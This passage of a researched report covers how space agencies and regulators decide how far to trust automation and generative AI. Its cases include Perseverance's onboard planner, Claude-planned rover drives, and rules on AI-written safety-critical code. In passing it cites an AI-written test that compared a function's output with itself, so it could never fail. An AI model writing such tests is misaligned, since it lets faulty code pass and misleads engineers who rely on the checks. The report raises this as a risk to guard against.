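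Both explanations can be true, because reviews differ in what they require people to find out. Reviewers who must get a new test or a photograph can discover that they were wrong, while those who only check for changes since the last approval will tend to reach the same conclusion again. Another signature on the Columbia analysis would probably have achieved little if the signer had seen only McCormack's summary. If a rule had required images after any large debris strike, NASA could have learned of the damage while the crew was still in orbit, though perhaps not in time to save them.

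Investigators also know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they did at the time. NASA rarely gives a successful mission the same scrutiny, so nobody knows how often successful teams also skip an end-to-end test or settle a doubt by e-mail. The Mars Climate Orbiter board did look at some successful missions, but it drew heavily on seven other failure investigations. If most successful projects had the same weaknesses, those weaknesses might still be dangerous but would not explain why one spacecraft failed and another survived.

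When the overstretched navigation team lost Mars Climate Orbiter, it was also successfully operating Mars Global Surveyor, which was already orbiting the planet. Global Surveyor had symmetrical solar arrays, so sunlight built up momentum in its flywheels much more slowly. A similar mistake about its thrusters would have done less harm and might never have led to an investigation.

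## How have space missions decided how much authority to give automation?

NASA's mission managers have usually given control to decision-making software gradually, and often only after a spacecraft had finished its main mission. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, a mid-2000s paper by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, reported that most managers considered such software an unacceptable risk and chose not to fly it.

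Traditionally, engineers send a spacecraft a list of commands with exact times, such as turning a thruster on and then off 2.3 seconds later. They can check every command before sending it, but if the spacecraft is not in the state they expected, it has to abandon the list and wait, nearly inactive, for a new one. Autonomous software is given a goal, such as keeping a camera pointed at a target, and chooses the commands itself. It handles unexpected conditions better, but engineers don't see its commands in advance.

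Freed and colleagues found the managers' distrust easy to understand. The software's decisions were hard to inspect. Researchers often wrote it, and their code was unlikely to meet flight standards. A mission that had the software custom-built became its first user. Freed and colleagues call a long history of use perhaps the best source of trust, preferably with many users and different applications. But software can't build that history until missions trust it enough to fly it.

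### Flying when there was less to lose

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in 1998 to try out risky technologies. One of them was Remote Agent, software that planned the spacecraft's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults. The original plan gave it full control for the whole mission, but it got only partial control, for two weeks when nothing critical was due. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports that Remote Agent ran the spacecraft in two scenarios, of 18 and 6 hours, and met all its test objectives.

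The software also froze in flight because of a deadlock, in which processes wait for each other indefinitely. Freed's *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, a draft of the same paper, reports that researchers had earlier analysed part of the software with a model checker and found five concurrency errors that extensive testing had missed. These are mistakes in how simultaneously running parts of a program interact. A similar error in a different part of the software caused the deadlock, and a later study concluded that a more automated checker would very likely have found that error. The managers' caution looks sensible in hindsight, since a deadlock during a critical manoeuvre could have been much worse.

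The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment was added to the satellite Earth Observing-1 only after the satellite had completed its main mission. According to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025), the experiment's planning software then stayed in use for more than 12 years.

AEGIS, which picks out rocks for a rover's instruments to examine, also built up its first flight record on an old spacecraft. JPL sent it to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, almost six years after landing. Operators let it do more and more of the steps in planning an observation before they let it make one. Curiosity has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016, and Perseverance had it for its main mission.

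### Starting with half an hour

Freed and colleagues proposed widening a system's authority in small steps to avoid "large leaps of faith." Managers might first let the software adjust the timing of actions, then their order, then the method of reaching a goal, and eventually the choice of goals.

Engineers' trust in automation grew gradually during a ground test of a water-recycling system at NASA's Johnson Space Center. They initially insisted that someone watch the control software overnight, but after three months they let it run alone. They also kept the ability to operate individual pumps and valves themselves, and to suspend an automatic shutdown for 20 minutes while they cleaned the equipment by hand.

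JPL later went through much the same stages with Perseverance's On Board Planner. Operators had been giving each of the rover's activities a fixed start time and some spare minutes in case it ran long. When an activity finished early, the rover stayed awake and wasted power. The planner can start the next activity sooner or put the rover to sleep.

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists using the planner within 90 days of landing among the project's goals. The planner took over on 5 October 2023, more than two and a half years after landing. Reich and Chien explain that the delay let testers replay plans from about 500 Martian days of real operations instead of using the random simulations they would have needed at landing.

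In its first trial on Mars, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities that moved nothing. The second trial added sleeping, waking, heating and radio contact. In the third, the planner ran a whole Martian day of real work. When regular use began, it could change when activities happened but not their order. JPL later let it reorder them and add optional ones if time and power allowed.

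The mission also had to prepare its staff, so more than 150 people took part in training and teams rehearsed switching back to the old system. For about six months, a specialist in the planner joined the people preparing each plan. Scientists were told that they would still decide what the rover did and when it was allowed to do it.

Waldram writes that trust "was established" once operators were used to the planner, developers had validated their ground models, and the mission was saving time and energy. Familiarity can also make people trust a bad tool, so the anomaly record is better evidence of whether the planner deserved trust. By January 2025 the planner had run 257 plans, and the team had filed 25 Incident, Surprise, Anomaly reports about it or the new procedures around it. Nobody filed this type of report about Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster data. None of the 25 problems forced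 a return to the old system, and engineers caught far more of them on the ground than on Mars.

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the planner had handled over 400 plans and 700 Martian days by December 2025. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10 percent.

JPL never switched on some of the planner's abilities because they weren't useful enough to justify the effort of testing them and fitting them into operations. Each extra piece of authority needed its own evidence, so an unused feature isn't always a sign of distrust.

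### Can a mission score trust?

Hobbs and colleagues, mostly from the US military, NASA and their contractors, proposed a more formal approach. Their Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels rate how mature a system is on one scale and how far people accept and understand it on another.

| Level | What readiness demands | What trust demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea for using autonomy, but no code | The designer accepts the concept's performance |
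| 2 | Research code and simplified simulations | The designer understands how it performs |
| 3 | An early prototype and low-fidelity simulations | A tester accepts and understands it |
| 4 | A full prototype and enough scenarios to judge reliability and safety | The tester does so in varied conditions, including some that could cause errors |
| 5 | Real-time tests with highly realistic inputs | An operator accepts and understands it in simulation |
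| 6 | Flight-standard code on suitable hardware | An operator does so in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A demonstration in space or very similar conditions | An operator does so in real operations |
| 8 | Success in all formal tests, including stress tests | An operator does so in varied conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | Successful missions for several programmes, with continued monitoring | The whole community of operators does so |

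The two scales are useful because a gap between them can reveal poorly calibrated trust. But the scheme doesn't specify how much authority a system should get at each level. An older scale by Sheridan, which Freed and colleagues cite, has ten degrees of authority, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the human. A mission would need some rule connecting the scheme's levels to these degrees of authority.

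The top levels are also very demanding. Perseverance's planner could work perfectly for a decade and still not reach readiness Level 9 if no other programme used it. Trust Level 9 requires universal acceptance, which might be a bad sign if it meant that everyone had stopped looking for faults.

The draft also needs correcting, because its description of code at readiness Level 7 repeats the Level 3 wording about early prototypes, although Level 6 already calls for flight-standard code. The paper's only worked example is an imaginary neural network that docks satellites, and it includes a request for readers to report any real applications. It is unclear whether any mission has used the levels to make a decision. JPL described its steps for Perseverance's planner simply as "crawl, walk, run".

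### Two drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Anthropic's AI model Claude had largely planned. JPL describes the project in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), and Anthropic gives further details in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

Human planners normally study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover picks up new instructions. For these drives, JPL's engineers gave Claude images from a camera orbiting Mars, data on slopes, and material from their years of driving the rover. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates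 from an earlier rover mission.

The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions. They made only minor changes to the route. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not received gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the engineers divided that part of the route more precisely.

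JPL's announcement overstates the AI's independence when it describes a route created "without the input of human route planners". NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that human drivers planned the first stretch of the second drive using the rover's own pictures of the ground ahead. JPL also says the AI used the same images and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the missing ground pictures.

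### What stood between Claude and the wheels

Almost every safeguard on these drives already existed. According to Anthropic, the team used its everyday simulation. The engineers could correct the plan before sending it and presumably could have refused it. Neither organisation names the person who gave final approval.

Once the drive began, the rover's AutoNav software still chose the exact path between waypoints. It photographs the ground as the rover moves, maps hazards and steers around them. On the second drive, the team also marked "keep-in zones", and AutoNav could choose routes only inside them. Claude was adding a new kind of planning to a rover that already did much of its own steering. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance has driven more than 90 percent of its distance autonomously.

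New flight software goes through a stricter approval process, in which JPL polls named approvers before sending the software to Mars. In 2025 the driving team could not finish its tests in time because engineers had removed motors from the test rover for another experiment. The project went ahead with the update but kept new driving features switched off until the team had tested them. Claude's routes were ordinary drive commands, so they probably didn't need this approval.

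The drives support the idea that an organisation can use a tool it does not yet trust if it already has a good independent check. Claude produced a plan that people could examine before the rover moved. Aviation applies the same principle when it exempts tools whose output someone verifies. But the On Board Planner revises its schedule about 16 times on an average Martian day. No one on Earth can approve each revision, so JPL had to test the planner itself at length.

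This comparison is limited because the planner now runs the rover's whole day, while Claude planned two drives. Managers might have been more willing to risk a brief demonstration, even with weaker checks. The explanation also works only if the check can catch the tool's mistakes. Even a simulation with half a million variables won't reveal soft sand if its description of the ground is wrong.

Experienced people can make that mistake too. While planning Perseverance's climb out of Jezero Crater, the team judged a slope called Summerland Trail simple because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The surface turned out to be much looser, and many drives stopped early. If Claude and its human reviewers both judge sand by its appearance, the reviewers may not catch Claude's error. The rover's own limits on wheel slip are a more independent check because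 they depend on how much the wheels actually slip. But they only work if they stop the rover before it gets stuck, as Spirit did in 2009.

Another Perseverance system finds the rover's position on an orbital map, using a fast processor whose memory has at least 46 unreliable bits. JPL therefore has the system repeat the calculation and accepts a position only if two answers agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026 the first attempt failed and the next two matched. Repeating the calculation catches random memory faults but not a mistake in the map, because every run uses the same map.

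### After the demonstration

The drives show that Claude could turn orbital images into rover commands that passed JPL's normal checks with few changes. They provide very little evidence of how often it would make a serious mistake, because two successes can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 78 percent. The drives also tested the whole system, including the engineers' corrections and AutoNav's steering, so even a long run of safe drives would not by itself measure the quality of Claude's plans.

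The distances were not exceptional either. Perseverance had driven 411.7 metres in one day that June, and by August it had beaten Opportunity's one-day record of 219 metres on 37 days.

The main accounts of the demonstration are still a press release, an image caption and a company's web page, so a detailed technical report would help. Maimone and colleagues cover the rover's operations from September 2024 to December 2025 but don't mention the demonstration, even though JPL quoted co-author Vandi Verma about it.

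There is little evidence of later use. In August, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes. In October, JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) described AutoNav as steering between waypoints that "rover planners on Earth" select. That suggests people still do most of the route planning, though it doesn't rule out occasional help from AI.

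Staff losses give JPL a strong reason to want more help. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left the rover's robotic operations team, and JPL could replace only 40 percent of them because of budget cuts. Maimone and colleagues equate the departures to 53 percent of the team's size. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect Claude to halve the time they spend planning routes, but a short-staffed team has less time to review those routes.

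JPL could test Claude further without risking the rover by having it plan routes over ground that Perseverance has already crossed, without giving it the results. Engineers could then compare Claude's uncorrected waypoints with the slopes, sand and wheel slip that the rover encountered. JPL would learn much more about Claude's mistakes from a few hundred such routes, including Summerland Trail, than from two successful drives.

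## What do current rules say about using generative AI in safety-critical software?

JPL could put Claude's routes through checks that already existed. An engineer who asked an AI assistant to write the valve function would likewise have to apply existing rules, because as of December 2026 few rules deal directly with AI-written code. Most of what space agencies and aviation regulators have published about AI concerns models that run inside a product, such as a neural network that steers a docking spacecraft. AI that helps people write ordinary code falls mainly under older rules on tools and generated code. Much of the newer material is advice that a project can decline.

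### NASA recommends caution

*Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, topic 8.25 of NASA's software handbook, gives advice for assurance staff. Until agency policy changes, it recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical applications unless "the appropriate authority", which it doesn't name, has approved a documented AI safety case and risk controls.

The safety case should cover the ways the AI could cause harm, such as inventing an answer, misusing a tool or losing accuracy as real conditions move away from its training data. It should also describe the safeguards, the conditions in which the AI may operate and the risk that remains. NASA wants projects to review the safety case at key decision points, where the agency decides whether a project continues.

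NASA also calls for approval gates on the actions of AI agents, which plan and act using software tools. Projects should write down what an agent may do on its own and what happens when a situation falls outside those limits. Depending on the risk and how fast the system works, they can choose whether a person approves actions in advance, supervises and steps in, or is not involved.

Later in the same topic, NASA is more permissive: "You can use AI as safety critical code". The project must first vet its plan for developing, training and testing the AI, and be able to explain why it is using AI there and whether anything else will check the AI's actions. But NASA warns that nobody has a provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles. These statements are compatible if approval is based on the whole system, for example one in which a simple conventional program limits what the AI can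 command. However, a manager under schedule pressure could quote only the statement that supports their plan.

It is unclear whether the recommendation applies to the valve function. If an assistant writes the code and engineers verify it, no AI runs on the orbiter. NASA's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include the assistant, and its advice covers AI in decision workflows as well as in products. However, many of the safeguards it describes, such as monitoring the AI during operation and cutting it off when it breaks a limit, make sense only for AI running in the product.

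### What binds a NASA project

NASA's Topic 8.25 is guidance, even where it uses the word "must". The binding document is NASA's software directive, NPR 7150.2D, and NASA states that AI has to satisfy all of the directive's requirements. The directive predates ChatGPT, so engineers have to work out how its clauses apply to generative AI.

SWE-146, the requirement for auto-generated code, is the closest match for AI-written code, and NASA lists it among the requirements that topic 8.25 extends. Under SWE-146, the valve function would need the same verification whether a person or an AI wrote it. The project would also have to control the generator's version and input. It could save the prompt and record which model the engineer used, but the supplier may withdraw that model, and the same prompt may produce different code. The team should therefore preserve the source code itself, because it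 can't reproduce most AI-written code the way it can reproduce a conventional generator's output.

NASA's list of related requirements omits SWE-136, which obliges projects to accredit the tools they require to develop or maintain software. SWE-136 remains in force, but a team could argue that it doesn't cover an AI assistant, because the engineers could write the function by hand and so don't *require* the tool. Topic 8.25 doesn't directly address this argument.

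When the product itself contains AI, the problem is test coverage. The directive requires full MC/DC coverage of the decisions in safety-critical components, but a neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, with very few decisions. A handful of tests could therefore reach 100 percent coverage and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned. In its handbook, NASA acknowledges that traditional coverage doesn't work for neural networks and asks projects to show that each component of the network affects its output. This is a sensible interpretation, but the handbook can't waive the directive's requirement.

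NASA also expects projects to archive the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data. A team that uses a commercial language model over the internet usually can't access either.

### AI that drafts the paperwork

In May 2026, NASA published advice that deals more directly with AI as an engineer's assistant. It suggests using generative AI to draft review checklists, match requirements to the evidence they need and outline an IV&V plan. NASA's Johnson Space Center has also said that NASA is interested in using AI to find bugs, generate test cases from specifications and check compliance with the software directive.

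In its May advice, which it presents as best practice, NASA says qualified engineering and assurance staff must review and approve whatever the AI produces. Projects should trace this output to the official requirements, control its versions, and record who reviewed it and why they accepted it. Where AI affects requirements, verification or the analysis of test data, projects should also plan for independent assessment and make sure the work is reproducible. NASA's examples of AI-made material are plans, checklists, code comments and evidence mappings, not source code.

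NASA has used AI on the handbook too. According to NASA's published tracking table, staff added "AI raw content" to many of the handbook's pages in 2025, including those on tool accreditation and auto-generated code. The table shows when people added and reformatted the text but doesn't list anyone who checked it. NASA may keep that record elsewhere, but if it doesn't, the handbook falls short of the agency's own advice.

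### Do override rates show that people are checking?

NASA advises projects to measure human oversight by override rate, the proportion of AI outputs that people reject or change, and by time on task. Few other rules ask anyone to measure whether reviewers are still paying attention. Neither number is easy to interpret, though. If the AI is wrong in a proportion *e* of cases, and a reviewer rejects a proportion *h* of its wrong outputs and *f* of its right ones, then

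override rate = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The project team sees the override rate but usually doesn't know any of the three quantities that determine it. If 4 percent of an AI's outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer would override 4 percent of all outputs. So would a reviewer who accepted every wrong output and rejected about one in 24 correct ones because she disliked their style.

A high override rate can be just as misleading. In the 240-person experiment described earlier, the overall rate was about 31 percent, which would have looked vigilant, but participants would have done better by accepting everything.

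Time on task has a similar weakness. The people who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked did not rush, but they still missed more defects than those who worked alone.

A project could estimate *h* directly by planting known errors in some of the outputs. Even without them, a sudden shift is worth investigating. If reviewers start to spend half as long on each change, the AI's output may have become easier to check, or they may have stopped checking it.

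### The Defense Department draws a firmer line

The US Department of Defense's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation* says generative AI is suitable for repetitive code, documentation and test outlines. For software "tied to life, safety, kinetic effects, or weapons systems", it says AI may help people review logs or documents but may not generate executable logic.

Where the department allows AI-written code, it wants teams to test and scan the code, have a person review it, and label it in the source. Teams should also log the prompt, model and output, and link them to the resulting change. The department discourages pasting code from a browser chatbot because that leaves no such record. Each team should decide who is accountable for the code it commits.

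This is the clearest restriction from any of these bodies, but it may also have the least authority, because it is followed directly by a note that the document is a draft and "should not be disseminated yet". A contractor might sensibly follow it, but it is not a binding rule.

The draft also doesn't specify whether AI may write tests for safety-critical software. The department counts tests as code and recommends AI for outlining them in general. A strict reader would conclude that AI may not write safety-critical tests, since a test is executable. This matters because a bad test can hide a fault in code that looks correct. Seres gives the example of an AI-written test that compared a function's output with itself.

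The department warns against trusting AI output because it "looks right" and against distrusting it where it could help. It advises treating the output like work from a junior developer. The FAA takes almost the opposite view in a roadmap on AI in aircraft and their operation, which lists "avoid personification" among its principles. The agency wants people to treat AI as a tool so that responsibility stays clearly with humans.

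Comparing generative AI to a junior developer is a useful reminder to check its code, but it could mislead reviewers about where to look for errors, because an AI that misunderstands the task can still write tidy code.

### Aviation regulators have not written rules for AI coding assistants

The FAA has no specific rule on whether manufacturers may use generative AI to write airborne software. It set an interim policy for its own employees and contractors in *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025). The policy barred them from citing AI output as direct evidence or authority for a decision, according to AIN's *FAA Sets Interim AI Policy Agency Personnel* (2025). An FAA official therefore couldn't approve software on the basis of a chatbot's assessment that it was safe. The policy didn't apply to companies seeking approval, and its cancellation date was 23 March 2026.

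Manufacturers still have to meet the ordinary rules of DO-178C. The valve function's author could use the assistant on an aircraft project, but using it wouldn't let her skip any checks.

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI inside aviation systems, in a document called NPA 2025-07. EASA wrote them in response to the European Union's AI Act and hopes to create a framework that different parts of aviation can share. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit this framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

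Separately, EASA has proposed a third issue of its technical guidance, a concept paper on AI. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to systems that may operate with no human present. EASA (2026) still listed both documents as proposals when it described its approach for a September conference of aviation authorities.

Neither proposal fills the gap on development tools. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "AI-based tools" separately from the rulemaking task in EASA's plans for 2024 to 2027. EASA has therefore recognised the question, but for now a European manufacturer using an AI coding assistant relies on the same tool qualification rules as an American one.

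### European space rules fit AI-written code awkwardly

European space projects usually follow standards from ECSS, a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry. Each project tailors the standards to its needs, and they bind a supplier when its contract applies them. ECSS (2025) revised its standard on software product assurance in April 2025, and the requirements on automatic code generation follow much the same logic as aviation's:

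- Tests of generated code must achieve the same objectives as tests of handwritten code.
- If a team uses the generator to justify skipping verification or testing, it must verify and validate the generator at least as rigorously as the code.
- The records must separate the checks on generated code from those on handwritten code.

But ECSS defines automatic code generation as generating source code "with a tool from a model", where the model is a design, such as a control diagram in Simulink. A language model is the tool in this definition, and a request in ordinary English is not a model in that sense. On a literal reading, AI-written code might therefore count as ordinary code. It would still need full verification, but the team might not have to record its checks separately, and reviewers could lose track of which parts a machine wrote. A project can avoid this by stating in its plan that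 the requirements for generated code also cover AI-written code.

Some of the standard's general requirements are stricter than its requirements for code generation. Teams must complete the planned verification of an output before using it as an input to later work. A team therefore couldn't have three AI agents write the requirements, design and code in turn and leave all the checking until the end. ECSS also bars people from validating software that they helped to design or code, which would presumably exclude an engineer who had prompted the AI. Its rule for reviews is looser, because each project defines how independent a reviewer must be from the author. A project that uses AI-written code therefore also has to decide who counts as the author.

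Suppliers must retest critical software after changing any tool that affects the executable program. A new compiler can alter a program even when its source code stays the same. Updating an AI assistant does not change existing source code, so the team could rebuild the program and confirm that the result is identical. ECSS allows this method for minor tool changes. If the team used the updated assistant to rewrite the code, they would have to start testing again.

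None of this was written with language models in mind. ECSS revised its companion standard on software engineering on the same day, and the standard's list of main changes does not mention AI. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) offers non-binding guidance on AI inside the product. Hedegaard explains in *Advancing the European Space Industry with AI* that ECSS began this work because its software standards did not easily accommodate machine learning.

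Speakers at an ESA conference on software assurance in September 2025 disagreed about how much AI tools could do under these standards. In *How To use AI solutions when engineering systems and software*, Rodríguez Dapena (2025) argued that AI could automate much of the coding and testing without lowering quality, although people would still need to review requirements and designs thoroughly. She listed tool qualification as essential because it would let projects waive some ECSS requirements. Seres, who considers that qualification infeasible for language models, wanted suppliers to declare their use of AI in the software product assurance plan, which the customer can examine.

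Both speakers' companies sell AI services. Fonseca, Nunes and Silva (2025) were more cautious about their own prototype, which nobody had used in production. In *Automated AI-Driven Code Repair*, they warned that it was "not assumed to be compliant by default".

### Can a language model write the safety case?

NASA recommends using a safety case to get AI approved for safety-critical use. Safety cases take a lot of work. One for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so engineers have a reason to ask a language model for help.

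Two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether there was any science behind this idea. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 works that proposed using language models on such arguments. Seven wanted the model to write all or part of an argument. Six wanted it to suggest "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail, and four wanted it to translate parts of an argument into a formal notation. (Some proposed more than one use.)

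Only eight of the 14 works described a study of how well the idea worked. Four quizzed the model on safety-case notation, asking, for example, how many kinds of element a diagram can contain. Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers are in online manuals, and knowing the notation doesn't show that a model can judge whether a system is safe.

Six works tested whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, researchers asked a model for defeaters, or reasons to doubt, for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had identified. But the examples in these tests came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been repeating their training data. The examples were also small and academic, and lacked most of the material that aviation standards require.

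Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody has shown that language models can handle full safety arguments in any field, and that these tools remain "experimental". They also doubt the promised savings, because they see thinking as the hard part of writing a safety case and expect automating the typing to save little. If a model writes the draft, people supervise the argument instead of building it, and nobody knows how well they do that. Graydon and Lehman list 14 questions for experiments to answer, including whether people would still notice evidence against the argument and whether certification would cost less overall. They also want any AI tool compared with cheaper help, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

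The survey's criticism of the evidence is convincing. Its prediction that models will struggle with unusual cases is weaker, because it rests partly on a general view that language models produce text without regard for truth. Such a model could still be accurate at a particular task, and only testing can show whether it is. The survey also predates the models engineers use now. These may well do better on the same tests, but higher scores wouldn't rule out memorised answers or show how well people supervise the models.

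Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, thinks engineers should justify using AI for now, but expects that they may later have to justify not using it. He also distinguishes people who produce a good safety case *because* they struggle with it from people who produce one *despite* the struggle. AI could help the second group a great deal, but it might remove the work that makes the first group's safety cases worth having.

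This problem would be most acute for a NASA team that used AI to draft the safety case for its own AI. The approving authority might read a fluent argument that no engineer had needed to think through. NASA's advice to have qualified staff review AI-made documents would apply, but Graydon and Lehman found no evidence of how well people review safety-case arguments.

The table compares the main rules and guidance for each body.

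| Body and use of AI | Permitted use | Evidence | Approver | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA: AI inside a product | Non-safety-critical uses, and others with approval | AI safety case and risk controls, plus compliance with NPR 7150.2D | "The appropriate authority" | Recommendation, but NPR 7150.2D is binding |
| NASA: AI-written code | Within limits the project sets for generated code | Same verification as handwritten code | Project manager, with a technical authority for exceptions | Binding, through general rules on generated code |
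| NASA: AI-drafted plans and evidence | Drafting and analysis | Traceable sources, controlled versions, recorded review | Qualified engineering and assurance staff | Advice |
| Defense Department: AI-written code | Routine code, but no executable logic for safety-critical or mission-critical software | Tests, scans, peer review, logged prompts | Human reviewer | Draft guidance |
| FAA and EASA: AI-written code | No AI-specific rule | Full verification, or a qualified tool | Certification authority | Accepted way to meet binding regulations |
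| EASA: AI inside aviation systems | AI that assists or works with people | AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Depends on the rules for each area of aviation | Proposal |
| ECSS: AI-written code | No AI-specific rule | Same test objectives as handwritten code, and a verified tool if it replaces checks | Delivery review board, including engineering and product assurance | Binding where a contract applies it |

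## How do engineers in regulated companies respond to these rules?

Regulators wrote few of these rules with AI assistants in mind, so companies have had to fill the gaps with their own policies. In interview studies from 2026, engineers described using generative AI mostly under human review, and some said people could not review its output as fast as it arrived. They also described tools that did well in trials but stayed out of production because nobody could say how the tools would fail.

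### Who the researchers asked

In *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) report on focus groups and brainstorming sessions with ten senior experts from four companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. They identified 14 challenges and 11 emerging practices, such as saving prompts alongside code.

Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies for *Agentic AI in Industry*. They placed each company on a six-level scale by the most advanced use of AI that had reached production. Seven companies used AI as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as code review, and one had several agents working together under human direction.

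In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) examined how organisations justify their trust in AI. They interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including defence, driver assistance, banking and aviation, and used the answers to build a "health check" that companies can apply to themselves.

All three groups recruited people who already worked with AI, so companies that had avoided it are largely missing. The studies are also not independent of one another, since Bosch and Holmström Olsson worked on two of them and all three received funding from Software Center, a partnership between Swedish universities and companies. The interviewees described their own workplaces, but researchers did not watch them work, unlike in the NASA ethnography.

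In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify possible uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by the harm an error could do, how independently the model acts, and how easily people can see errors in its output. They warn of both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection, but an analysis of possible uses can't show how common either is.

### Reviews and records

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that every company that gave agents limited tasks required a person to at least verify the results. One safety-regulated company required two evaluators for code review. At companies that used AI only as an assistant, two participants said they could write code for complex or specialised tasks faster than they could check and debug the AI's version line by line. Participants also feared losing track of their own codebase as the AI produced code faster than people could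 review it.

Software engineers in general report something similar. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), participants said that AI often sped up their work but shifted their effort to supervising, correcting and verifying its output. AI can still save time overall. One company in the 12-company study reported that its code-review agents had cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours.

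The most ambitious experiment was at a safety-regulated company, where a group of agents broke down malfunction scenarios, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements. A person evaluated only the final table, to avoid biasing the earlier steps. The system did not reach production because safety-related use required documented limits on its behaviour, which nobody could supply. One participant said, "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool".

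The company was right to hold back, and the rule wasn't the only reason. A person who sees only the finished table will struggle to notice a malfunction that the agents never considered. In Thomas and Wagner's terms, a missing hazard is hard to observe. An engineer can run a function and see that it fails, but nothing in a table shows that a row is missing.

Record-keeping was another problem for engineers. Some support products for ten years or more and may need to show how the software was built. One of Sun and Staron's experts said his company could archive a ten-year-old compiler, "but not the LLM". One participant's company had started saving every prompt it used for production code, while another said there was no process for this yet.

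Sun and Staron suggest that reproducibility may have to be loosened to mean that regenerated code behaves the same way under fixed constraints. That would be a concession, because a team can check that two files are identical in seconds but would have to repeat much of the verification to show that two different programs behave alike.

### Blame and permission

Engineers in these studies said less about personal blame than one might expect from the experiments on accountability, though people may be reluctant to admit to a fear of blame in a focus group. Sun and Staron's participants raised blame mostly as a legal question, asking who owns code that an AI wrote and who is liable for it. At one company, developers hesitated to try AI tools because doing so made them look less productive against ordinary performance targets, not because of any safety rule.

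Companies sometimes refused permission to use AI tools and sometimes never gave it. A machinery company had blocked outside AI tools, and a participant who worked there complained that its leaders wanted people to adopt AI but gave teams no mandate to do it. Several of the four companies had set up internal approval procedures for AI-written code, often involving a compliance team or an "AI champion" who looked at legal and ethical issues.

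### Four ways of establishing trust

Bosch and colleagues found that their interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what people expect, does so consistently and does nothing else. The interviewees differed on how to establish that a system is trustworthy, and the researchers sorted their answers into four approaches.

- **Operational trust** comes from watching results in use and correcting what goes wrong. A supplier of crew-planning software for airlines, where AI generates 22 percent of production code, works mainly this way.
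- **Engineering trust** comes from risk analysis, staged tests and review gates.
- **Statistical trust** means accepting a set margin of error and watching for the system to drift outside it.
- **Containment-based trust** treats the model as untrustworthy and limits what it can see or do. A government platform, for example, masks personal data before the model receives anything.

An organisation can combine these, but the stakes limit its choice. If a crew-planning program produces a bad roster, some of the roughly 10,000 people on it will soon ask why. A propellant valve that may have to close only once in a mission gives no such feedback, so its developers can't rely on operational trust.

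A software architect working on driver assistance was aiming for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate from use alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving for one car. He told the researchers that his field did not yet have the methods to support such a claim.

One practitioner, whose company modernises old business software, said "I don't trust AI at all". Yet the company runs autonomous agents to work out how old systems function, with human validation and quality gates, so here too adoption would be a poor guide to trust.

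### What it cost to validate factory software

People in the medical device industry have long argued over whether rules like these keep useful tools out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software that manufacturers use to run production and keep quality records, such as programs that inspect parts, order materials or track complaints. These programs are separate from the software inside the devices, so the case applies to infusion-pump code only by analogy.

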